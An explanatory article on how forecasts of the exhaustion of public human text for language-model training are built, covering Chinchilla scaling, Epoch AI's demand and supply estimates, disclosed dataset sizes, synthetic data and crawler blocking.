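# How forecasts of when human text runs out treat synthetic data

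## What a data-exhaustion forecast calculates

A data-exhaustion forecast estimates the year in which developers will train a single language model on as much text as people have made publicly available. A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers have more than doubled the size of these collections in a typical year, while the supply of public text grows by perhaps a few per cent. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published the two best-known forecasts in 2022 and 2024. Both rely on an experimental finding about how much text a model of a given size can use.

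### Why larger models need more text

Developers measure text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; rewritten 2024) uses tokens instead of words because some languages put no spaces between words, and instead of bytes because file size depends heavily on compression.

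A model's dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in its training text. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of someone who studies 100 different photos of birds. Their dataset size is 100, no matter how many times they look at each photo. One full pass through the data is called an epoch.

The size of the model itself is a count of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. More parameters and more tokens both mean more arithmetic. Researchers count this arithmetic, the training compute, in floating-point operations or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find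 how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4. For N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget, loss was clearly lowest at one model size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones had too little text to learn from. As the budget rose, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate, each roughly with the square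 root of compute. A hundred times more compute is therefore best used for a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times more text.

The ratio between the two stays near 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. For the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Gopher had scored 60.0%. Their estimates for other sizes show how fast the need for text climbs:

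| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 205 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion |

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the table lists for a model of that size. The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large-scale runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and saw signs that they might still be overestimating the best model size at high compute budgets.

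Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to how the earlier team had judged short training runs. It had used the intermediate results of longer runs, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Under the old rule, hardly anyone would have worried about running out of text. If compute rose 100,000-fold from the level used to train Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the old rule would require about 6 trillion tokens and the new rule several hundred trillion.

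A developer may have good reasons to depart from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who overtrain a model, using more tokens per parameter, usually want a small model that is cheap to run. GPT-3 and Gopher were undertrained, meaning they used fewer tokens per parameter.

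### The blog post that raised the question

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will write next. The second term is a penalty for the limited size of the model and the third a penalty for the limited amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots, found that the original constants fit them poorly, and estimated new ones:

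L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Gopher's calculated penalty is 0.05 for limited model size and 0.13 for limited training text. For Chinchilla, both penalties are about 0.08. Making Gopher larger could have removed at most the 0.05.

In a widely read 2022 post, "chinchilla's wild implications", the blogger nostalgebraist argued that if models and data have to grow together, the supply of high-quality text limits how large a model is worth training, and that the field would soon reach that limit. The post used the original constants, which exaggerate the need for text. For Gopher's compute budget, they give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula agrees with the usual 20. The correction lowers the post's estimates of how much text is needed, but its argument mostly holds, because at 20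 tokens per parameter a trillion-parameter model still needs about 20 trillion tokens.

### Two curves and a crossing

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) started from the post and tried to estimate when the bottleneck would occur. They drew two curves and kept the same design in 2024.

The demand curve is the dataset size of the largest training runs, projected forward year by year. One way to project it is to extend the past trend. Another is to forecast the compute of the largest run and work out how much text would be compute-optimal for it. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

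D = √(20C/6)

Strictly, this D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so it equals the dataset size only when training makes a single pass through the data.

The supply curve shows the stock of text. The raw stock is all the human-written text of a given kind that exists. The effective stock excludes low-quality text and includes the gain from training on the rest more than once. On a logarithmic scale, demand climbs steeply and supply is almost flat. The exhaustion date is the year in which they meet.

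In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their two methods of projecting demand gave nearly the same median for high-quality text, in 2024, but medians of 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text, because the projections diverge more over a longer period. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) replaced the two categories with a single effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated an 80% chance that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A compute-optimal training run on the full stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the estimated compute of GPT-4.

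Simple arithmetic gives a date close to the median forecast. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and at the historical growth rate of about 2.4 times a year they would be thirty times larger in just under four years. The date depends little on the exact stock, since twice as much text would postpone the crossing by less than ten months. The published interval is several years wide because Villalobos and colleagues treated both curves as probability distributions, and the growth of demand is uncertain.

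Some estimates of the stock are smaller than 300 trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets close to that size. This figure is a count of existing text, so it is not directly comparable to an effective stock, which includes the gain from repeated use.

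### What the date does not mean

The word "exhaustion" is somewhat misleading, because text remains available after a model has trained on it, and any number of developers can reuse it. After the crossing, developers can no longer match each increase in compute with a proportional increase in human text.

Models could keep improving for some time after that. Developers could undertrain, enlarging the model while the data stay fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could yield the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The gains level off because a larger model reduces only the loss formula's penalty for limited model size, not its penalty for limited text. The researchers also expected developers to spend far more on finding other data and on learning more from the same data once text became scarcer than compute,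 and they thought these efforts would likely succeed.

The date therefore depends on dataset sizes growing as projected and on nobody finding a good substitute for public human text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues themselves called the assumptions behind their projections unrealistic. In a staff poll, members of the institute gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That estimate was not calculated from the two curves, but it is a better guide than the exhaustion dates to how much trouble the institute expected.

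### Synthetic data

The substitute that gets the most attention is synthetic data, training text that a model has generated or rewritten. The term covers quite different kinds of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for example, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) generated text from scratch, taking only the topics from a human source. They drew keywords at random from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters on those topics, with definitions, examples and exercises.

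In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used models to rewrite web pages as tutorials, question-and-answer lists, tables, or mathematical word problems with worked solutions. They released FinePhrase, which contains 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. Such a collection adds new tokens to a dataset, but its facts come largely from pages that the forecasts already count.

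A third method is to have a model attempt problems and keep the solutions that pass a check. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can often do the checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of recent reasoning models, which developers trained on millions of model-generated chains of reasoning whose individual steps could be verified.

To add synthetic data to the supply curve, a forecaster needs to multiply the number of synthetic tokens by a substitution rate, which is the number of tokens of fresh human text that one synthetic token replaces at equal model performance. Villalobos and colleagues left synthetic data out of their 2024 stock estimate because they judged that it had reliably helped only in narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. For the headline date, this is equivalent to a substitution rate of zero.

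## How future demand for text is projected

Villalobos and colleagues built their final demand curve by giving equal weight to two projections, one based on the past growth of datasets and one on forecasts of compute.

### Extending past growth

In 2022 the researchers found that language datasets had been doubling in size every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9 months), or growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. The largest dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words.

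This rate soon proved too low. Extended to April 2024, it gives 4.4 trillion words, or about 5.5 trillion tokens. That month, Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even the fastest growth rate in the 2022 interval would have given only half that number.

For the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a new trend to about 80 models and found growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The yearly factor is therefore 10^0.38, or about 2.4, and the doubling time is nine and a half months. They started the projection from about 10 trillion tokens. Without the uncertainty, the projected dataset size in year y is

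D(y) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(y − 2024)

This gives 24 trillion tokens for 2025, 58 trillion for 2026, 138 trillion for 2027 and about 330 trillion for 2028.

The projection's starting point is uncertain because the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two of the largest models of the time, had not disclosed how much text they used. The researchers left both models out of the trend. As a check, they calculated that compute-optimal training of such models, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have required about 13 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest disclosed datasets. Epoch AI's online database has since listed 4.9 trillion data points for GPT-4. Even if that entry counts words, it is less than half of the earlier estimate.

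The same database page gives a faster growth rate for language datasets, a factor of 3.7 a year, but no new exhaustion date. If demand grew that fast, it would reach the supply of text more than a year earlier. However, the page's table suggests that the largest datasets have grown at close to the old rate. They went from 370 billion data points for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

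### Working backwards from compute

A trend line takes no account of cost. Processing more text takes more compute, and chips, electricity and money all limit how much compute a developer can get. The compute-based projection includes these limits. It uses the formula that follows from training on 20 tokens per parameter:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 400 trillion tokens, calculated as the square root of 20C/6, where C is the compute in FLOP. The model would have a twentieth as many parameters, about 20 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expect a run of roughly this size in 2028, when their curves for demand and stock cross. Training on 300 trillion tokens, their headline estimate of the stock, would take about half as much compute.

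Because of the square root, datasets can keep growing 2.4-fold a year at the compute-optimal ratio only if compute grows almost sixfold a year.

The values of C come from a 2022 forecast by Tamay Besiroglu and other researchers, who extrapolated from the growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022. Their wide range includes scenarios in which spending on compute rises to 1% of world output. The resulting demand curve stays close to the historical trend until around 2030, then flattens as more compute becomes harder to obtain.

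Because both projections extend growth from overlapping periods, their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. A later change in how developers use their compute could make both wrong.

### Averaging the two projections

For every future year, each projection is a probability distribution over dataset sizes. Villalobos and colleagues combined them as follows:

F(x) = ½ F_H(x) + ½ F_C(x)

F_H(x) is the probability, according to the historical projection, that the largest dataset in a given year has at most x tokens. F_C(x) is the same probability according to the compute-based projection. If, for some year in the 2030s, the historical projection gives a 20% chance that the largest dataset has at most 1,000 trillion tokens and the compute-based projection gives 70%, the mixture gives their average, 45%.

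The mixture keeps the full range of both projections, whereas averaging the two dataset sizes would produce a compromise that neither projection supports. A simulation could produce the same mixture by tossing a coin on each run to decide which projection to use.

The researchers chose a mixture because the historical projection is simpler but seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about how far compute can grow. They thought combining the two projections represented their uncertainty well. They set the equal weights by judgement rather than from data. The weights make little difference to the median date of 2028, since the two projections nearly coincide until 2030, but they do affect the probability of a much later date.

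### Dataset sizes disclosed since 2024

The token totals that developers of language models publish usually refer to pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a broad collection of text and sometimes images. The table below compares some of the largest disclosed totals with the 2.4-times trend, starting from 10 trillion tokens in July 2024. The figures up to August 2025 come mostly from Epoch AI's database, but the exact total for Kimi K2 comes from its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Most of the later figures come from developers' publications, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) and pages by Xiaomi and NVIDIA (2026).

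| Model | Date of release or report | Disclosed total (trillion tokens) | 2.4-times trend (trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 8 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 19 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 26 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 40 |
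| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | April 2026 | 27 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | June 2026 | 33 | 54 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | August 2026 | 23.5 | 62 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | August 2026 | over 20 | 62 |

The largest total in the table rose from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion in April 2025, a factor of 2.4, and then stopped rising. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is about 60% of what the trend implies for June 2026. If the trend started from Llama 3 instead, it would imply about 100 trillion tokens by then, three times DeepSeek's total.

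Two larger totals are for models that handle more than text. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout. An unconfirmed figure of 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5, the sister model of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, would match the trend, but Xiaomi describes it as "native full-modal", so its total presumably includes a lot of data other than text.

The plateau may not extend to the largest training runs, which the forecast is about. Epoch AI's table, which ends in August 2025, has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that their model was three to six months behind the best closed models, and they named GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as slightly stronger at reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from the published totals whether the companies behind those models have kept multiplying their datasets by 2.4 a year.

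Meta has also become less consistent about disclosing how much data it uses. It published totals for Llama 3 and Llama 4, but *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), its report on a smaller model, describes the pretraining data as web documents, code, mathematics, multilingual text and images without giving a total. The report's design tests used 550 tokens per parameter for this type of model. If the final model, with about 30 billion parameters, used the same ratio, the total would be roughly 16 trillion tokens.

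Such estimates can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That is almost six times the trend for that month. OpenAI had published only the training time, 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Converting hours to tokens requires assuming how efficiently the chips ran, what numerical precision they used, and how much of the time was spent on pretraining. Changing the assumed precision alone moves the result from about 94 to 188 trillion. The calculation also gives the number of tokens processed, which is larger than the dataset if the model was trained on the same text several times. For gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, the table lists 23 trillion. If OpenAI used the same dataset for both models, 150 trillion tokens would be between six and seven passes over it.

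### What the totals count

Published token totals often include repeats, which Our World in Data excludes from its definition of dataset size. The LLaDA team trained on two samples of 10 trillion tokens each from the same source, then twice on a selected set of 1 trillion, then on 1.5 trillion tokens of mostly long documents. The total of 23.5 trillion therefore includes at most 22.5 trillion distinct tokens, and fewer if the two large samples overlap.

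Tokens also differ in length from one model to another. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens using a vocabulary in which one token can cover several words, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other vocabularies it compared.

Some of the totals include synthetic data. Arcee, a US developer, generated more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in the dataset for its Trinity Large model, mostly as synthetic web text. The pretraining mix for Microsoft's earlier Phi-4 was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens, and had a model rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens for it. Synthetic text can also spread between developers through public datasets. About 70% of the Motif 3 corpus comes from NVIDIA's public pretraining collection.

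Other developers try to keep generated text out of at least part of their data. DeepSeek's engineers filtered mass-produced and templated pages from their web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality that can result from training on model output. At a later stage, they added data from models working on tasks, to improve coding. Meta's team pretrained Muse Glimmer on what they call organic data and introduced synthetic data, including worked reasoning, only afterwards. But for 95% of pretraining, Muse Glimmer was trained to match the probabilities that a larger Meta model, Muse Spark, had assigned to each possible next token. This method, called distillation, uses another model's predictions about human text without adding to the token count.

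The largest disclosed totals have been roughly flat since April 2025, and an unknown part of them is synthetic or repeated tokens, so demand for human text has grown even less than the totals suggest. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into Trinity Large, the model used about 9 trillion tokens of human text, less than Llama 3 used in 2024. The developers who disclose their totals may lack the compute to use more text, or they may get better results from a smaller, more carefully selected dataset, so these figures don't show that human text has already run out.

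The disclosed figures can also be used to test the compute-based formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and this smaller number determines the compute. Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gives only 5.7 trillion tokens for that much compute. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion parameters in use out of 744 billion, and the formula again gives about a sixth of the actual total. Both estimates are too low because the developers overtrained these models relative to the parameters in use. Overtraining brings the exhaustion date forward.

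### Reinforcement learning

The compute-based projection assumes that developers spend all their training compute on one pass over existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the text it learns from. People may supply the tasks and the scoring criteria, but this takes far less human writing than pretraining does.

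Training on generated text also takes more compute per token than training on human text. Generating each token adds about 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6 for training on it. Generating text that the developer then discards uses compute as well.

Several developers in the table describe such a stage. Kimi K2 was trained in both real and simulated environments. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, used reinforcement learning on each, and then combined their abilities in one model. During this last step, the combined model wrote answers and learned from the specialists' assessments of them. Xiaomi used a similar procedure for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with specialists for areas including mathematics, safety and the use of software tools.

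The Muse Glimmer team collected Muse Spark's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and kept those that scored high enough. They kept multiple attempts at the same task if the attempts differed or came from different points in Muse Spark's training. A developer can turn one human-written task into many training texts this way.

These accounts establish that reinforcement learning is in wide use, but not what share of training compute it takes. The share matters a great deal for the forecast. If a developer spends a fraction f of the training compute on reinforcement learning, only (1 − f)C remains for pretraining, and the formula becomes

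D = √(20(1 − f)C/6)

The effect on a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be:

| Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Text for compute-optimal pretraining |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 408 trillion tokens |
| 10% | 387 trillion tokens |
| 50% | 289 trillion tokens |
| 90% | 129 trillion tokens |

Ignoring reinforcement learning therefore makes the projected demand for human text too high and the exhaustion date too early. The error is small if reinforcement learning uses a moderate share of compute. Using half of the compute for reinforcement learning reduces demand for text by 29%, which would postpone the exhaustion date by about five months at the historical growth rate. A rising share also slows the growth of demand. If total compute rose a thousandfold while reinforcement learning's share went from zero to half, demand for text would grow 22-fold instead of 32-fold.

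This correction applies only if reinforcement learning takes compute away from pretraining. The forecast of C extrapolates from growth up to 2022, before developers used reinforcement learning on today's scale. If they have added it on top of the pretraining compute the forecast expected, the demand for text stays the same. Reinforcement learning could even increase demand indirectly, because it involves generating many attempts. This takes less compute with a small model, and developers overtrain small models on more text to make them perform well.

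The correction changes only one half of the mixture because the other half, the historical projection, has no term for compute. The historical projection will keep growing 2.4-fold a year until someone refits the trend to newer datasets.

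## How the stock of usable human text is estimated

Villalobos and colleagues inferred the raw stock of human text from quantities that are easier to measure, such as the number of internet users and web pages. They then estimated how much of that text is good enough for training. Between 2022 and 2024, their estimate of the raw stock changed little compared with its uncertainty, but their estimate of high-quality text grew at least fivefold.

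### The 2022 estimates

In 2022 the researchers put nearly everything that people say or write on digital devices into a category they called low-quality text. They modelled its size in five ways:

| Model | Main assumption | Result (words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded speech | People produce 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices process 0.5% to 50% of them | 160,000 to 2.6 million per person per year |
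| Internet users | The average user's output stays constant over time | 10,000 to 100,000 per user per year |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs account for 5% to 40% of the internet | 8.9 to 110 trillion per year |
| Indexed websites | Search engines list tens of billions of sites with 500 to 50,000 words each | 10 to 1,000 trillion in total |
| Common Crawl | About half the text in each monthly crawl is new | 8.3 to 44 trillion per year |

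Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages, and most open training datasets start from its archive.

Together the models gave a stock of about 700 trillion words, or 875 trillion tokens, with an interval spanning three orders of magnitude. The interval is wide partly because several inputs were little more than guesses and because the models measure different things. The speech model includes phone calls and video meetings, which developers could hardly collect, while the Common Crawl model includes only pages that one organisation has copied.

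The high-quality stock was much smaller, about 9 trillion words. The researchers built it up from three kinds of text:

- Books: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, assuming 100,000 words per book and counting only digitised ones.
- Scientific papers: 0.6 to 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words each.
- Computer code: 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words, from the public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

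The midpoints of these ranges add up to about 4.3 trillion words. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in the training datasets of the time, so the researchers scaled up the sum to estimate the total. Dividing 4.3 trillion by 40% gives just under 11 trillion words, slightly more than the published figure.

The rest of the high-quality stock was mostly web text. The method counted web text only in proportion to the supply of curated sources such as books, papers and code, regardless of how many good web pages existed.

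### Counting the indexed web

For the 2024 paper, the researchers estimated the amount of text on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They used Google's index to represent the whole indexed web and estimated its size from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages.

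Villalobos and colleagues repeated this calculation for 100 words, ranging from common to rare. The median result was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They took Google's result counts from its interface for programmers. Google's ordinary search page showed about half as many results for the same words, so using its counts would have halved the estimate.

In Common Crawl, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The raw stock is therefore

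250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 438 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion tokens. The difference probably comes from how the researchers handled uncertainty. They gave each input a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, then repeatedly drew a random value for every input and calculated the stock. Some of the central values they quote are not in the middle of their intervals on that scale. For bytes per token, the 95% interval runs from 2 to 5, so the log-normal median is √(2 × 5), or about 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 instead of 4 gives 553 trillion tokens. The published median lies between this figure and the one calculated with 4.

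The difference is tiny compared with the 95% interval, which runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the number of pages, where the upper bound is twelve times the lower. The estimate for Common Crawl alone is 130 trillion tokens, with an interval from 100 trillion to 260 trillion. It is much more precise because the number of pages in the archive is known.

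The calculation also assumes that Common Crawl is a representative sample of the web. About 45% of its pages are in English, but by one outside estimate only 20% of web content is. If the lower figure is right and both Google and Common Crawl are missing pages in other languages, the true stock could be up to 2.25 times larger.

The growth rate of the stock is also uncertain. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, which surprised the researchers. New pages may be replacing dead ones, or Google may be dropping less useful pages to limit the size of the index. The researchers assumed that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

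As a cross-check, the researchers estimated the stock from the number of internet users. Using statistics from large platforms, they calculated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this amount by the number of users in each of the other years and added up the results. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion.

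This total includes text that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web. It is a loose check because it is six times the main estimate. It would rule out an indexed web of 10,000 trillion tokens, but it is consistent with both 200 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

### How much web text is good enough

Villalobos and colleagues concluded from two experiments published in 2023 that they had been too strict about web text. In the first, Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb, a 5-trillion-token dataset, by carefully filtering Common Crawl and removing duplicates. The filtering removed around 30% of the text. Models trained on the result outperformed models trained on curated collections, so high-quality text did not have to come from books and papers.

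Marion and colleagues tested how much web text is worth keeping. They started with part of Common Crawl, which standard filters had reduced to 20% of its original size. They ranked the remaining documents by several measures of quality, including perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. Models performed best when trained on half of the remaining text, or 10% of the original.

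From these results, Villalobos and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. This range is a judgement that doesn't follow directly from either experiment. Making both cuts, first 30% and then half of the rest, would leave 35%, near the top of the range. The bottom matches the 10% that Marion and colleagues kept, but that was 10% of the original crawl, which was 50% of the deduplicated text.

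If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, the stock is between 51 trillion and 204 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion in 2022. The researchers call this a fivefold increase, which matches only the low end of the range. Repeated use of the text then raises the effective stock to about 300 trillion tokens.

Later datasets also suggest a figure in the lower half of the range. Epoch AI reports that the developers of FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web text, kept about 15% of the original tokens. If many of the discarded tokens were duplicates, the share of deduplicated text they kept would be higher. The team behind the open language model *Apertus* (2025) started with FineWeb and removed more pages.

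The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure of 10 trillion high-quality tokens implies a much lower share, 2% of the estimated indexed web or 8% of Common Crawl. Such a strict standard is hard to reconcile with training totals of more than 30 trillion tokens, although some of those tokens are synthetic or repeated.

The usable share of human text may not be fixed. A filter that gives the best results when text is plentiful may be too strict when text is scarce, because a developer could then gain more from training on mediocre new pages than from training again on good ones.

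### Private messages, images and video

The 2024 headline estimate covers only public text. Villalobos and colleagues also made rough estimates for other kinds of data, converting images and video into the number of text tokens that would hold as much information:

| Kind of data | Estimate (trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Social media and other closed platforms | 760 |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 |
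| Email | 625 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

The estimate for closed platforms starts with the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. Dividing each amount by the platform's share of web traffic gives four results, which range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens and have a geometric mean of 760 trillion.

The estimate for instant messages is based on Meta's apps, which handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020. The researchers converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, which gave 165 trillion tokens a year. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message and a yearly total closer to 260 trillion. For email, they assumed that only a tenth of messages are unique, since most are advertisements or newsletters.

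The figures for images and video depend mainly on how many text tokens each image or second of video is considered equivalent to. Estimates for an image range from about three to several hundred, and the researchers settled on 30 for both an image and a second of video. In a later analysis of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI used 22 instead. With about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, this gave roughly 400 trillion tokens combined. Audio added perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more.

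Villalobos and colleagues left private messages, images and video, and scientific data out of their estimate. They thought developers were unlikely to use private messages on a large scale because of legal problems and because the messages are spread across competing platforms. They expected images and video to be less of a bottleneck than text because people can easily produce more of them. If all the camera sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as the web contains. Scientific data, such as astronomical measurements, are also plentiful, but nobody had shown that they help train language models.

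These are reasons to treat public text as a separate resource, but other data may still be useful, and the later analysis counted images, video and audio. Its estimate was 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens available by 2030, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The upper end is twenty times the upper end of the 2024 estimate of the effective stock, partly because it assumes up to 100 tokens per image and ten passes over the data.

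### Text that developers may not crawl

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks certain crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Two such crawlers are OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. The 2024 estimate doesn't account for these requests. It counts the pages in Google's index, and many sites that ask GPTBot to stay away still allow Google's search crawler. If developers respect the requests, they have less text than the estimate suggests.

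In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the share of tokens in three training datasets derived from Common Crawl, including RefinedWeb, that came from websites that completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. The share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the sites that contributed the most text, it was between 20% and 33%. A loss of 7% would reduce the raw stock from 510 trillion to 474 trillion tokens.

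Terms of service could restrict much more of the text. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% to 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or the use of the data. Excluding all of those tokens would cut the stock roughly in half. Most crawlers ignore such terms, though a site may be able to enforce them in court.

More recent studies mostly count websites instead of tokens. Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026) reports the widest count, which covers 71.5 million live sites and was done by the research firm Piperic. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) and AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) cover popular sites, and Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) covers news sites.

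| Sites | Date | Share that block | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71.5 million live sites | November 2026 | 4.8% (GPTBot) | Lahore Times |
| Top million | August/September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* |
| Top 10,000, where robots.txt was readable | November 2026 | 16.8% (GPTBot) | AnswerIndex |
| Top thousand | August/September 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot) | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* |
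| Almost 100 of the biggest UK and US news sites | January 2026 | 79% (at least one training crawler) | Tobitt |

Popular sites block crawlers more often, so the share of text that is blocked could be well above 4.8%. Some samples also undercount sites that block crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that lists of Slovak sites taken from Common Crawl left out about a third of the sites that opt out of AI training, because sites that block CCBot don't appear in its archive.

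The extent of blocking could also change quickly, because a few companies write the robots.txt files for many sites. In Piperic's count, 71% of the sites that block GPTBot have a list of blocked crawlers identical to one that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, inserts when a customer switches on an option. Lawenda found that an opt-out reaches between 60% and 95% of a provider's sites when it is on by default, but at most 2.1% when owners have to switch it on.

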